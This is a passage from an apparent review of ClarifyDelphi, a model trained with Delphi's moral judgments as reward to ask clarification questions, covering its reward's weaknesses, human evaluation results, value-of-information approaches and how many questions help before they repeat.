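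### What the reward inherits from Delphi

Human raters found that ClarifyDelphi's questions were more often defeasible than those picked by divergence, even though the latter scored better by Delphi's numbers. Pyatkin and colleagues take this as evidence that Delphi's probabilities are "not always perfectly calibrated". If Delphi were well calibrated, people would agree with it about 80% of the time when it gives "bad" a probability of 0.8. A badly calibrated model may raise a probability from 0.2 to 0.8 because of a detail that would hardly change a person's judgment, and the reward counts the whole increase.

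Calibration may not be the only cause. The imagined answers could be unrealistic, or fusion could have garbled them. With any noisy judge, picking the highest of 14 scores also favors questions that scored too high by accident. ClarifyDelphi trains on the same scores, so it has the same problem, but the penalty and the averaging over many thousands of questions probably reduce it. If so, the modest rise in divergence is partly a good sign, and a system that raised divergence further could well ask worse questions.

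The reward requires less of Delphi than giving advice does. Delphi can be too harsh or too lenient about coffee in general, as long as its judgment changes when the toddler is mentioned. Responding to context is one of its strengths. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), notes that it handled small changes of context better than the models in the earlier ETHICS study. In its makers' test with 259 situations, its judgments also moved in the same direction as people's. But the divergence also depends on the size of the shift, which Delphi matched less reliably. ClarifyDelphi was also trained with a version of Delphi built on T5-large, which Jiang and colleagues found less accurate than the 11-billion-parameter version they used for their main results.

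The reward doesn't train ClarifyDelphi to ask about a fact if Delphi's judgments don't reflect that fact's importance. Delphi judges eating with the left hand in India to be acceptable, so asking "Where are you eating?" would get almost no reward, even though the answer matters a good deal to the other diners. But Delphi's judgments do reflect some customs. Jiang and colleagues report that it calls greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, so asking where the greeting took place would probably be rewarded. ClarifyDelphi can learn to ask about a local custom only if Delphi has already learned that custom from its mostly American data.

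*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi questionnaires designed for people and found it a markedly incomplete description of morality, even for English-speaking North America. The paper also notes that Delphi is sensitive to phrasing, which is awkward for a reward that compares Delphi's judgments of two machine-written sentences.

Delphi may also react to differences that should not matter. If it judged killing a cute bear more harshly than killing an ugly one, "What does the bear look like?" would earn a high reward for no good reason. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports an odd distinction that Delphi actually made, calling becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". In the tests on human rights, adding one word, so that the statements said people "should have" a right instead of "have" it, cut Delphi's failure rate from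 1.3% to 0.2%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Delphi had learned to distinguish how things are from how people want them to be. They may be right, but a fusion model that adds or drops a "should" could still create or hide a difference that has nothing to do with the user's answer.

Extreme acts cause a further problem. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query that people can reason through but Delphi may not. The simulator is meant to write the best excuse it can for any act. If a bad excuse changes Delphi's judgment, a question about an attempted poisoning can score well, and ClarifyDelphi learns to ask for context where none is needed.

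*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) calls Delphi an inconsistent model of normative ethics. A user who reads Delphi's verdict "it's wrong" can at least disagree, but someone who gets a question from ClarifyDelphi has no way of knowing that Delphi's judgments influenced which facts it asks about, or which questions dropped out during training because the answers didn't change those judgments.

The 2025 article describes a hybrid version of Delphi meant to address some of these weaknesses. It breaks a situation into parts, collects judgments on each from Delphi and from ten moral rules, and chooses the verdict that best fits them all. It did 3.7% better than Delphi on morally charged situations designed to cause errors, and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. The hybrid might be a steadier source of reward, but it wouldn't fit the current formula because it produces a single verdict instead of three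 probabilities. The reward would have to be cruder, such as 1 if an answer flips the verdict and 0 otherwise, and would no longer register answers that only weaken a judgment.

### Could a newer model replace Delphi?

The obvious improvement is to use the same training method with a better judgment model. A current general-purpose model would very likely account for the norm against eating with the left hand in India, and it would be much harder to get it to approve of genocide. But no published work appears to have trained a moral question-asker this way. Recent work on rewarding clarification questions deals with other tasks, where it is easier to tell what a question achieved.

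*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) introduces CIGAsk, a training method for tasks with a known correct answer. A separate, fixed model estimates the probability of that answer before and after the user replies to a question. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first, so a reply that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 earns the logarithm of 4. A reply that lowers the probability earns a negative reward. ClarifyDelphi's reward has no such penalty for misleading replies, since a misleading fact can separate two judgments as effectively as an important one.

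That safeguard is hard to copy because a moral situation seldom comes with a correct verdict. Researchers could treat most people's judgment of the full story as correct, but this would bring back the complaint about averaging moral opinions. Probably the best argument for Pyatkin and colleagues' approach is that it compares two imagined answers without having to say which verdict is right. Both methods sensibly keep the judge fixed during training, so the question-asker can't raise its score by making the judge more generous.

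ClarifyDelphi's reward also doesn't account for whether the user could answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers software tasks, rewards its question-asking model, CLARITI, for questions that a typical user could answer. CLARITI loses reward for questions that the task description already answers, generic questions and several questions about the same thing. *Asking What Matters* reports that CLARITI, with 8 billion parameters, matched GPT-5's success rate on the tasks.

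ClarifyDelphi's filter addresses the first of these problems, but its training doesn't account for whether users know the answer. For the situation "agreeing to go out with someone who bullied you", ClarifyDelphi asked, "Why are they bullying you?" The simulator can always generate two contrasting motives for the bully, so the question may score well even though the user may not know the answer. The question also assumes the bullying is ongoing, when the situation puts it in the past. Rewarding answerability would discourage questions about other people's motives, or turn them into questions about what those people did or said.

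A newer judge would not necessarily be consistent either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested how language models assign blame in everyday dilemmas when the presentation changes but the moral evidence doesn't. Small wording changes had little effect, which is encouraging given Delphi's trouble with phrasing. Changing the point of view had a larger effect, and so did changing the prompt format, such as whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation.

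A training process can hold the format fixed. It can also fuse both answers into sentences with the same point of view, so that any bias is more likely to affect the two judgments equally. A harder problem is that the instability was concentrated in borderline cases, where a clarification question is most useful and the judge's inconsistency is easiest to mistake for the effect of an answer.

Training the judge to be more consistent may not solve this. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model generated arguments about moral dilemmas from literature, such as those in *Les Misérables*, compared those arguments in pairs, and was trained on the results. The paper concludes that training can make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgment. For training a question-asker, a judge whose verdicts never reflect the toddler would be worse than one whose verdicts sometimes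 do. Before using a new judge, researchers would do better to repeat the test with the 259 situations on pairs of answers to the same question, and check whether the judge's verdicts change about as much as people's do.

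## Judging whether a question is good

Training raised the divergence between Delphi's judgments, but Delphi also supplied the training reward. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore needed a test that didn't depend on Delphi to show whether people find the questions better.

The researchers decided not to rely on judging a system's question by how closely it matched one of the five that crowdworkers had written for the same situation, because a question can be good even if none of those workers thought of it. For example, a system might ask someone who tips which country they are in.

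Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*, tested metrics that score a question by its similarity to a reference question. They used reading-comprehension datasets, where each question has to fit a passage and a given answer. For 96 examples from one dataset, they had people write a second question and had GPT-3.5 write a statement that reused words from the original question without asking anything. When scored against the original with ROUGE, the statements averaged 0.40 and the new human questions 0.34. The four other reference-based metrics also scored the statements higher, including BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of counting shared words. The problem is probably worse for clarification questions, because their writers choose what to ask about as well as how to word it.

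A looser comparison helps a little. *CLAIM* (2026) checks whether a question concerns the same kind of missing information as the reference. By that standard, the three tipping questions about service quality would match each other, but "Can you afford to tip?" would still count as a miss.

Experts often disagree about which question is best. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) gave posts from technical help forums to ten system administrators, with ten possible clarification questions for each post. Two of these experts read each post, chose the best question and marked any others that would be reasonable to ask. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.15 on the best question and 0.58 on which questions were reasonable, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Asking people whether a given question is worth asking therefore makes more sense than looking for the one right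 question.

### Two rounds of rating

Pyatkin and colleagues had crowdworkers rate one question from each system for each of 500 test situations. In the first round, they marked whether each question was grammatical, relevant (someone might plausibly ask it about this situation) and informative (it asked for something the situation didn't already state). For "Jason tells his girlfriend he wants to have a baby", the instructions give "Who tells his girlfriend he wants to have a baby?" as an example of an uninformative question. If at least two raters gave a question the lowest mark for relevance or informativeness, it did not go on to the second round.

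In the second round, raters first judged the situation as generally ok or generally not ok. They then said whether they could think of an answer to the question that would change their mind, and whether they could think of one that would make them more certain. The instructions give the example "I took the car from my neighbor", which most people would call not ok. The answer to "Did you ask your neighbor beforehand?" might be yes, which could change that judgment. The answer to "What did you do to the car?" might be "I trashed it", which could confirm it. No answer to "What color is the car?" could change or confirm the judgment.

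A question counts as defeasible if the rater can think of both kinds of answer. Raters marked only yes or no each time, so the form did not record which answers they had in mind.

Nearly all the questions passed the first round. Every system scored at least 0.98 out of 1 for grammar, and even the weakest system had 448 of its 500 questions pass. ClarifyDelphi had the most questions rated relevant and informative, but most of the difference between the systems appeared in the second round.

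Some published examples of ClarifyDelphi's questions, from outside the 500 test situations, show the purpose of each criterion. For "paying more when you are able to because you make more", the system generated "What are you making?", which is grammatical but confuses earning money with making things. For "respecting your friend's wishes", it generated "What is your friend's wish?" This question is defeasible because the answer could change the judgment, since the friend might want privacy or help with a burglary. For "smoking in one's own home", it generated "What are the risks?" This question could meet every criterion, but it leaves the user to identify the risks, which is the adviser's job.

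### ClarifyDelphi against simpler systems

The researchers compared ClarifyDelphi with five simpler systems. One was the starting model, before any reinforcement learning. Another always asked a question beginning with "why". The other three each wrote questions from 14 different openings and picked one. The discriminator picked the question that a classifier rated most relevant. This classifier had been trained to tell the crowdworkers' questions for a situation from similar questions about other situations. The two pipelines picked the question with the highest divergence, one with the filter on simulated answers and one without it.

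| System | Defeasible | Rater can think of a reversing answer | Rater can think of a confirming answer | Average divergence (Delphi) | Answers that reversed Delphi's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.191 | 25% |
| "Why" questions | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Pipeline with filter | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.259 | 33% |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.144 | 21% |
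| Discriminator | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 21% |
| Pipeline without filter | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.53 | not reported | not reported |

ClarifyDelphi did best on all three human measures. Its ten-point lead over the starting model is good evidence that reinforcement learning improved the questions. Its seven-point lead over "why" questions is less certain. The published scores have no margins of error, but if each is a simple share of about 500 questions, the margin on the difference between two systems is roughly six points. Always asking "why" works fairly well, considering that it needs no reward model.

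Even so, more than half of ClarifyDelphi's questions were not defeasible, almost always because raters could not think of a reversing answer. They could think of a confirming answer for 73% of questions and a reversing one for 47%, and nearly all the questions with a reversing answer also had a confirming one.

Some of these failures may be due to the situations themselves. For example, it is hard to think of any answer that would turn people against "apologizing when you have done something wrong". Rating the crowdworkers' own questions in the same way would have shown how high a score is realistic, but the comparison didn't include them.

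### Where Delphi and the raters disagree

The filtered pipeline has clearly the best Delphi scores, with an average divergence 80% higher than the starting model's, but raters found its questions defeasible only one percentage point more often.

Without the pipeline, Delphi's scores and the raters' judgments put the other four systems in the same order. Divergence therefore seems to reflect question quality to some extent, but it becomes unreliable when a system picks whichever question scores highest. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. A developer who had only Delphi's scores would have chosen the pipeline.

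The reversal figures also suggest that Delphi's judgment changes too easily. They are percentages of answers, and each question has two simulated answers. Only one is meant to reverse the judgment, so a question that works perfectly would score 50%. At 33%, up to two-thirds of the pipeline's questions could have had a reversing answer, but human raters could think of one for only 37%. Part of the gap may come from the categories, because Delphi can move from "ok" to "good" while the raters could choose only "ok" or "not ok".

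### What the automatic measures miss

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Pyatkin and colleagues also tried two automatic measures. One uses a question-answering model that either marks the answer to a question in a text or indicates that the text doesn't contain it. A clarification question should ask for something the situation leaves out, so the score is the share of questions the model can't answer.

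This score correlated only 0.31 with human ratings of informativeness, so it accounts for about a tenth of the variation in them. One reason is that the model treats requests for detail as already answered. For "exterminating pests on your property", ClarifyDelphi reasonably asked "What kind of pests?", but the researchers note that the model would count this question as answerable from the text. An irrelevant question such as "What color is the car?" would get full marks because the text doesn't answer it.

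The other measure is BERTScore, which compares each question with the closest of the five crowdworkers' questions. This is more lenient than comparing it with a single reference, but a question unlike any of the five can still score badly.

On these two measures, performance hardly improves when more than 75% of the training data is used. But neither measure captures defeasibility, which the extra data might have improved, so this is only weak evidence that more human questions wouldn't help.

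### How likely is the decisive answer?

The human ratings and Delphi's divergence both depend on whether an answer could change the judgment, but neither accounts for how likely a user is to give that answer.

Rao and Daumé's method judges a question by how useful its likely answers would be. In their example, someone on a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system asks how to configure environment variables. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good reply, because the answer is likely to be useful and the person can probably give it. Asking for the make of their wifi card is worse, because it is unlikely to matter. Asking whether they run one particular version with one particular kernel is too specific, since the likely answer is "no" or "I don't know", and neither helps much.

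They formalized this as the expected value of perfect information, an idea from decision theory:

EVPI(q | p) = Σ P(a | p, q) × U(p + a), summed over the possible answers a

Here p is the post, q is the question and a is an answer. P(a | p, q) is the probability of getting that answer, and U(p + a) is how useful the post would be with the answer added. A question's value is the average of this usefulness over the possible answers, with likely answers counting for more.

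The neighbor's car shows how much difference the probabilities make. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the user asked the neighbor first and, separately, a 2% chance that they took the car to save someone's life. Either fact would make the act ok, and otherwise it is not ok. An adviser scores 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. (These numbers are invented.)

Without asking anything, the adviser should say "not ok", which is right 58.8% of the time (0.60 × 0.98). The two possible questions compare as follows:

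| Question | Chance of the decisive answer | Expected score after asking | Gain over not asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you ask your neighbor beforehand? | 40% | 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.988 | 0.40 |
| Was someone's life in danger? | 2% | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.608 | 0.02 |

The first question is worth 20 times as much as the second. But if Delphi's probabilities move equally far in both cases, the divergence is the same. Human raters would probably call both questions defeasible too, since it's easy to think of an answer to either one that would reverse the judgment.

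Rao and Daumé's formula gives the expected score after asking, without subtracting the score for not asking. It works for ranking questions about the same post, because the score for not asking is the same for each, but it can't be used to decide whether to ask at all. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, subtract both the value of acting immediately and a penalty for taking up the user's time. If that penalty is 0.05 in the car example, asking about permission is still well worth it, but asking about an emergency isn't.

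The calculation should also reflect how much harm a mistake would do, because a rare answer can justify a question if the harm is serious enough. If only 2% of people offering coffee are offering it to a toddler, the gain from asking "Who did you offer it to?" is 0.02 when all mistakes count equally. If wrongly approving coffee for a toddler counts ten times as much as any other mistake, the gain rises to 0.2.

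This approach needs more information than ClarifyDelphi's. Someone has to estimate how often users would give each answer and how bad each wrong verdict would be, and the second estimate is itself a moral judgment. The approach also assumes that a right verdict exists.

Rao and Daumé's results offer only modest support for the formula in practice. They collected about 77,000 forum posts, each with a question someone had asked and the reply, and trained their model on about 62,000 of them. For 27.7% of posts, the model's top-ranked question was one that at least one expert had called the best. The figure was 25.2% for a similar neural network without the formula and 17.5% for random choice. When the researchers removed the question actually asked on the forum from the candidates, the neural models no longer differed significantly.

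### Scoring questions by their results

More recent studies have chosen questions by the value of their answers, then measured how well the task turned out. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, and counted a correct diagnosis as worth ten times as much as a correct guess at an animal. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers allowed only yes/no and multiple-choice questions because these are the easiest to value. In moral situations, however, such questions are also the most likely to reveal which answer would excuse the user.

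In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with asking the question that most reduces uncertainty about what the user wants. Rewarding reduced uncertainty can favor irrelevant questions. For example, an adviser may not know the color of the neighbor's car, so asking would resolve a lot of uncertainty without affecting the verdict. ClarifyDelphi's reward largely avoids this problem because it compares only the judgments.

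On ambiguous factual questions, two uncertainty-based methods gave about as many correct answers as the value-based method, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. On simulated cooking tasks, the value-based method satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

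*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most precise test. It covers 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which the user knows facts that the AI system doesn't. Optimization software calculates whether each missing fact would change the best plan. Many of the facts that would change it have a "twin" that sounds equally important but wouldn't. In one task, the best plan changes if vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, but not if vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40.

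Before submitting a first plan, three of the four models tested learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, so their questions were only slightly better than indiscriminate. The fourth asked almost no questions and learned almost nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model, produced nearly perfect plans when it had all the facts from the start, but 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out when it had to ask for the facts.

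Twins would also make a good test of moral questions. The color of the car is too easy to rule out, so a harder control would be a detail that sounds morally relevant but changes nobody's verdict, such as how long the user has known the neighbor. Choosing such details would take ratings from many people, because no software can calculate what matters morally. The solver's measure of a fact's importance also ignores probability. The solver selects the plan with the best worst case, so a fact with a 2% chance of being true counts as much as one with a 40% chance.

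A good question does not guarantee a correct final answer. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two small models on conversations about financial data. The models learned to ask for clarification on about 70% of ambiguous requests, but after asking, one model answered correctly only 28% of the time and the other only 18%. Su and Healey conclude that the models' main problem is using the user's reply.

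That may be partly right, but their test can't distinguish a badly chosen question from a badly used reply. It counts any decision to clarify an ambiguous request as correct, whatever the model asks. Their simulated user also gives a helpful reply only if the question matches a reference question, so a good question that the dataset's writers didn't think of gets no useful answer. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) uses separate scores in search tasks for how often the system asks the right question and how often it does so and then makes progress. Scoring ClarifyDelphi the same way would help, since a good question can still lead to a bad judgment if sentence fusion garbles the answer.

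### Using a model as the judge

Other researchers ask a language model to rate the questions. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) does this for business queries such as "What is the forecast?", which doesn't specify a time period. One model asks the questions, a second plays the user, and a third grades whether the questions were relevant and clear, whether they covered everything missing, and whether the final version of the query matched what the user meant. All three roles used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the grader may well have missed the same things as the model it was grading.

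In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about images, a model judge agreed with people on 84% of ratings of clarification questions (kappa 0.66). A current model could probably handle the first round of ClarifyDelphi's evaluation about as well. The second round is harder to automate because the judge would have to predict which answers would change people's minds. Delphi's predictions were imperfect, so a newer model would need to be checked against human raters before anyone relied on its scores.

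### Imagined answers and real ones

Every ClarifyDelphi result depends on answers that either the simulator generated or the raters imagined, so the evaluation didn't test whether real users' answers led to better judgments. Later research hasn't tested this either. For example, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) studies how added context affects models' moral choices, but acknowledges that its single-turn format leaves out requests for clarification.

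Simulated users are more cooperative than real ones. In Tang and colleagues' study, 19 people played the user in 79 sessions. When the AI system proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to fix it. A standard simulated user did this in only 7% of its replies. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users included polite phrases such as "please" or "thank you" in 39% of their turns, about twice as often as people. Someone describing their own possible wrongdoing has more reason to be vague than someone planning delivery routes, so the gap may be larger for moral questions.

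Asking users whether they liked the questions wouldn't be enough to show that the questions were good. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before making its recommendation. The researchers designed some recommendations to break a requirement that the user had been given. People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendation (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81) and accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% among people who weren't asked questions. They were especially likely to accept a fault if it concerned something the assistant had asked about.

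A better test would compare the system's judgment after a real answer with a judgment based on the full story. Researchers could first try this with posts from r/AmItheAsshole. They could cut each post to one sentence, let the system ask its question, and have the original poster reply. They could then check whether the updated judgment had moved closer to the verdict of people who had read the whole post. This test would use real answers, but it would treat the majority's verdict as correct and still rely on the poster's side of the story.

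## How many questions help before they repeat

The human raters scored one question per situation, but a real conversation can continue after the first answer. ClarifyDelphi handles this by treating each answer as part of a new, longer situation.

For example, a user enters "stealing money from your parents". The system shows the user Delphi's judgment of that description and a question, "How did you steal the money?" The user says it came from a wallet. Sentence fusion turns this into "stealing money from your parents by stealing it from their wallet", and Delphi produces a judgment of the new sentence. The question generator then uses the same sentence to produce another question, "How much money did you steal?" Its only input is the latest description, so it has no separate record of earlier questions.

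### The three-turn limit

Pyatkin and colleagues stop the conversation after three turns, for two reasons. They observed that fusion starts to deteriorate after the third turn, making the questions less relevant and more repetitive. They also found that the first two questions can generally bring out the missing context that matters most to the judgment.

The researchers support neither reason with measurements. They don't report how many conversations they examined, how they identified repetition, or how much each turn changed Delphi's judgment. The limit is therefore a sensible setting for one system from 2022, but weak evidence of how many questions a better system could usefully ask.

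The second reason matters more for users. If the first two questions capture the central context, the quality of later ones makes little difference, but otherwise the system stops while a decisive fact is still missing.

### The published two-turn conversations

The researchers published seven conversations with two questions each. The last column below shows whether any plausible answer to the second question could reverse the judgment, which is the test the raters used. These verdicts are informal because no raters scored the second questions.

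| Situation | First question | Added by the answer | Second question | Could it reverse the judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| being judgmental | How are you being judgmental? | because I am silently judging them | What is the other person doing? | Yes |
| stealing money from your parents | How did you steal the money? | by stealing it from their wallet | How much money did you steal? | Only if the sum is tiny |
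| daydreaming sometimes | What are you daydreaming about? | about a vacation | What kind of vacation are you planning? | Hardly |
| getting some help when you're lost in life | Are you looking for help? | and stating that you are not looking for help | Are you having difficulty coping? | No |
| loving your friend platonically | What is your friend like? | because he is very nice | What do you like about your friend? | No |
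| getting cold feet before a wedding | Why are you getting cold feet? | because you only know your partner for 1 month | What is your relationship status? | No |
| being mindful of your health | How are you being mindful? | by working out | What are the benefits of working out? | No |

The best second question is "What is the other person doing?" Silently judging someone for their clothes is unkind, but few people would object to silently judging someone who is shouting at a waiter. Asking how much money someone stole mostly helps establish how bad the theft was, although taking a few coins for bus fare might be excusable.

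In the conversation about getting help, even the first question, "Are you looking for help?", repeats the situation. After the answer "no", the description is of someone who is getting help but says they aren't looking for it. The second question asks whether a person who is "lost in life" has difficulty coping. The questions about the friend and the wedding also ask for something the description already states or strongly implies. The question about working out asks for general knowledge that an adviser should have.

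Important questions remained in several of these cases. Nobody asked why the user stole the money, which is the obvious next question under the Path Model of Blame. Daydreaming is dangerous while driving, and exercise can become compulsive, so more context would have mattered there too. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the claim that two questions usually capture the central context.

### Why the questions repeat

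One cause is errors in the rewritten situation. When asked what the friend was like, the user said he was "very nice", but fusion added "because" and made this the reason for loving him. Each fused sentence is the starting point for the next, so errors accumulate. Suppose each fusion kept the meaning intact 90% of the time, a made-up figure for illustration, and nothing corrected the errors. The description would still be accurate in 73% of conversations after three turns and 53% after six. When fusion drops an answer, the generator may well ask for it again.

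Rewriting only once avoids much of this. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, a study of vague web searches, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model combine the original query with all the questions and answers in a single step. When the simulated user couldn't answer a question, the model left that point open more than 98% of the time instead of inventing a detail.

A current chat model can keep the whole conversation instead of rewriting, but it can still carry errors forward. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that models assume details the user hasn't given, then rely too heavily on those assumptions as the user adds information. A model that assumed a selfish motive for the theft might keep that assumption even after the user explained the motive.

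The second cause of repetition is that ClarifyDelphi was trained only to ask a first question. Crowdworkers wrote five alternative first questions for each situation, rather than five questions in sequence, and reinforcement learning scored one question about each original description. The generator was never trained on a description that fusion had already extended.

*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect repetition from such training. If a model draws each response from the same fixed set of probabilities, the chance that two responses match is the sum of the squared probabilities:

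chance of a repeat = Σ q(y)², summed over the possible responses y

Suppose a model asks "why?" 70% of the time and two other questions 20% and 10% of the time. Its second question will match its first 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), compared with 33% if all three were equally likely. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on a few responses, which makes repeats more likely. ClarifyDelphi's probabilities shift when the description changes, so this calculation fits it best when adding an answer changes them little.

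Training on whole conversations addresses this cause more directly. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded a small model for how many it had recovered by the end of a conversation. A repeated question wastes a turn, so this reward discourages repetition. When allowed one question per missing detail, the model recovered 28% of the details before training and 78% after. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask questions, so the gain came from the questions rather than better guessing.

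The third cause is that nothing decisive is left to ask. Once an adviser knows that the coffee was for a colleague who had asked for it, the time, the place and the color of the cup won't change the judgment. Even an ideal system would repeat itself or ask about trivia if it had to continue. Of the three causes, this is the only one that better engineering couldn't remove.

Researchers could find the cause of the repetition by having a person rewrite the situation correctly after each answer. If the repetition stops, fusion was causing it. If it continues, they could ask people for a question whose answer might still change the judgment. If people can think of one, the generator is causing the repetition, and if they can't, the conversation should have ended.

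Comparing wording alone can miss repetition. "Are you looking for help?" and "Are you having difficulty coping?" share few important words, but both ask about something the description already covers. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, therefore measures both how similar the wording is and how often a tactic from one turn reappears in the next. A similar measure for clarification questions could track the kind of fact each question asks for.

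### When to stop

A fixed limit ends every conversation at the same point, however much is still unknown. A better rule is to stop when the best remaining question is worth less than the user's time. Dong and colleagues write it as:

stop when max VoI(q) ≤ c

VoI(q) is the gain from asking question q, the maximum ranges over the questions the system could ask next, and c is the penalty for asking one question.

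Suppose an adviser would call the theft "not ok" unless one of three separate facts excused it. Verdicts score as in the example of the neighbor's car, and each question costs 0.05. Each row below assumes that the earlier answers excused nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

| Next question | Chance of an excusing answer | Gain from asking | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose money was it? | 25% (wages the parents had taken from the user) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
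| What did you need it for? | 10% (urgent medicine) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| How old were you? | 2% (a small child) | 0.02 | −0.03 |

The adviser should ask the first two questions and stop. If wrongly condemning the user counted three times as much as wrongly excusing them, the third question would be worth 0.06, so the adviser should ask it too. Asking "How did you steal the money?" would be worth almost nothing at any point.

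The rule can stop too early when two facts matter only in combination. Suppose the theft is excusable only if the user needed medicine and couldn't reach the parents, and each has an independent 40% chance of being true. Learning either fact alone leaves "not ok" as the more likely verdict, so each question appears worthless. But asking about the medicine, and then about the parents if the answer is yes, is worth 0.16, which exceeds the average penalty of 0.07 for asking. Pranav M R and colleagues make the same general point, that a question can be valuable because its answer makes a later question useful.

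A simple check guards against this mistake. According to *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), stopping is certainly right when even perfect information would not justify the cost. In the medicine example, perfect information would be worth 0.16, well above the cost of a question, so the adviser should look further ahead before deciding to stop. In the earlier example, perfect information would be worth only 0.02 after two questions, so no further question would be worth asking.

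In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the best number of questions depended heavily on the penalty for asking each one. In their combined test of animal guessing and medical diagnosis with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best fixed number was 15 at a penalty of 0.01 per question, 5 at 0.05, and zero at 0.20. Their own method still asked questions at 0.20 and scored worse than asking none, so the rule depends on how accurate the model's estimates are. Those estimates would probably be harder to make for moral situations, where there is no data on, for example, how often people steal from their parents to buy medicine.

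### How much each extra question adds

No published study appears to have measured how much a second, third or fourth question improves moral advice. The closest evidence comes from *Claw-Eval* (2026), which tested 13 models on 38 simulated professional consultations. The simulated clients revealed important information gradually, and most models averaged three to five rounds of conversation. A model's success correlated strongly with how well it targeted and ordered its questions (0.87), but hardly at all with the number of rounds (0.07).

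This is good evidence that long conversations don't make up for poor questions. But it compares different models instead of giving the same model more turns, so it doesn't show that extra questions are useless.

Huang and colleagues gave seven models 518 vague search queries and let them ask one, two or three clarifying questions. They then scored how much of a reference answer the resulting search recovered, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without questions, the score was 19.4. Averaged across the models, one question raised it by 4.9 points, two by 7.0 and three by 7.4, so each additional question helped less.

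The second question helped every model. The third helped five and slightly hurt two, although most of these differences were small enough to be noise. Pyatkin and colleagues observed a similar pattern. The models wrote all their questions from the original query, before receiving any answers, so a second question that builds on the first answer could well help more.

The simulated user could answer only from a fuller version of the query, so 60–70% of single questions got the reply "unknown". Questions about location failed 75–87% of the time, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about location in half of its single questions. Extra questions helped largely by giving the models another chance to get an answer. With GPT-5.2, the share of conversations without a usable answer fell from 62% with one question to 19% with three. But its search score was slightly lower with three questions than with one, so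 getting answers was not enough to improve the search. These failure rates would probably be lower when real people ask for advice, because they know much more than a written query contains.

Models often stop asking questions too soon. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that ten models tended to answer prematurely and performed much worse as conversations got deeper. The models trained by Pranav M R and colleagues recovered 7–13 percentage points fewer of the missing details when they could choose when to stop than when they had to ask one question per detail.

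Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score the whole conversation to penalize asking either too few or too many questions. A model gains a point for identifying what the user meant, and loses credit for the length of its messages and for redundant questions once the meaning is clear. On factual questions and product searches, models with similar accuracy differed substantially in when they stopped asking questions.

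For moral advice, a majority verdict would have to replace the user's hidden meaning. *BayesBench* (2026) already comes close by revealing posts from r/AmItheAsshole in segments and tracking a model's predicted verdict after each one. Revealing answers to the model's own questions instead of segments would produce the curve missing for ClarifyDelphi.

### How many questions people will answer

People seeking advice can be patient with questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) had ten people discuss their own health questions with two AI systems. One answered at once and then asked for more detail, while the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of the ten preferred to wait for the answer, and some compared the experience to talking to a doctor.

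That is a very small group, and people describing symptoms have an obvious reason to cooperate. Patience also depended on the type of request. In a later comparison involving 130 people, conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with a system designed to ask questions and 3.3 with an ordinary one. Conversations about other health topics showed no significant difference. Participants rated the questioning system as more helpful overall but had no clear preference for which to use next time.

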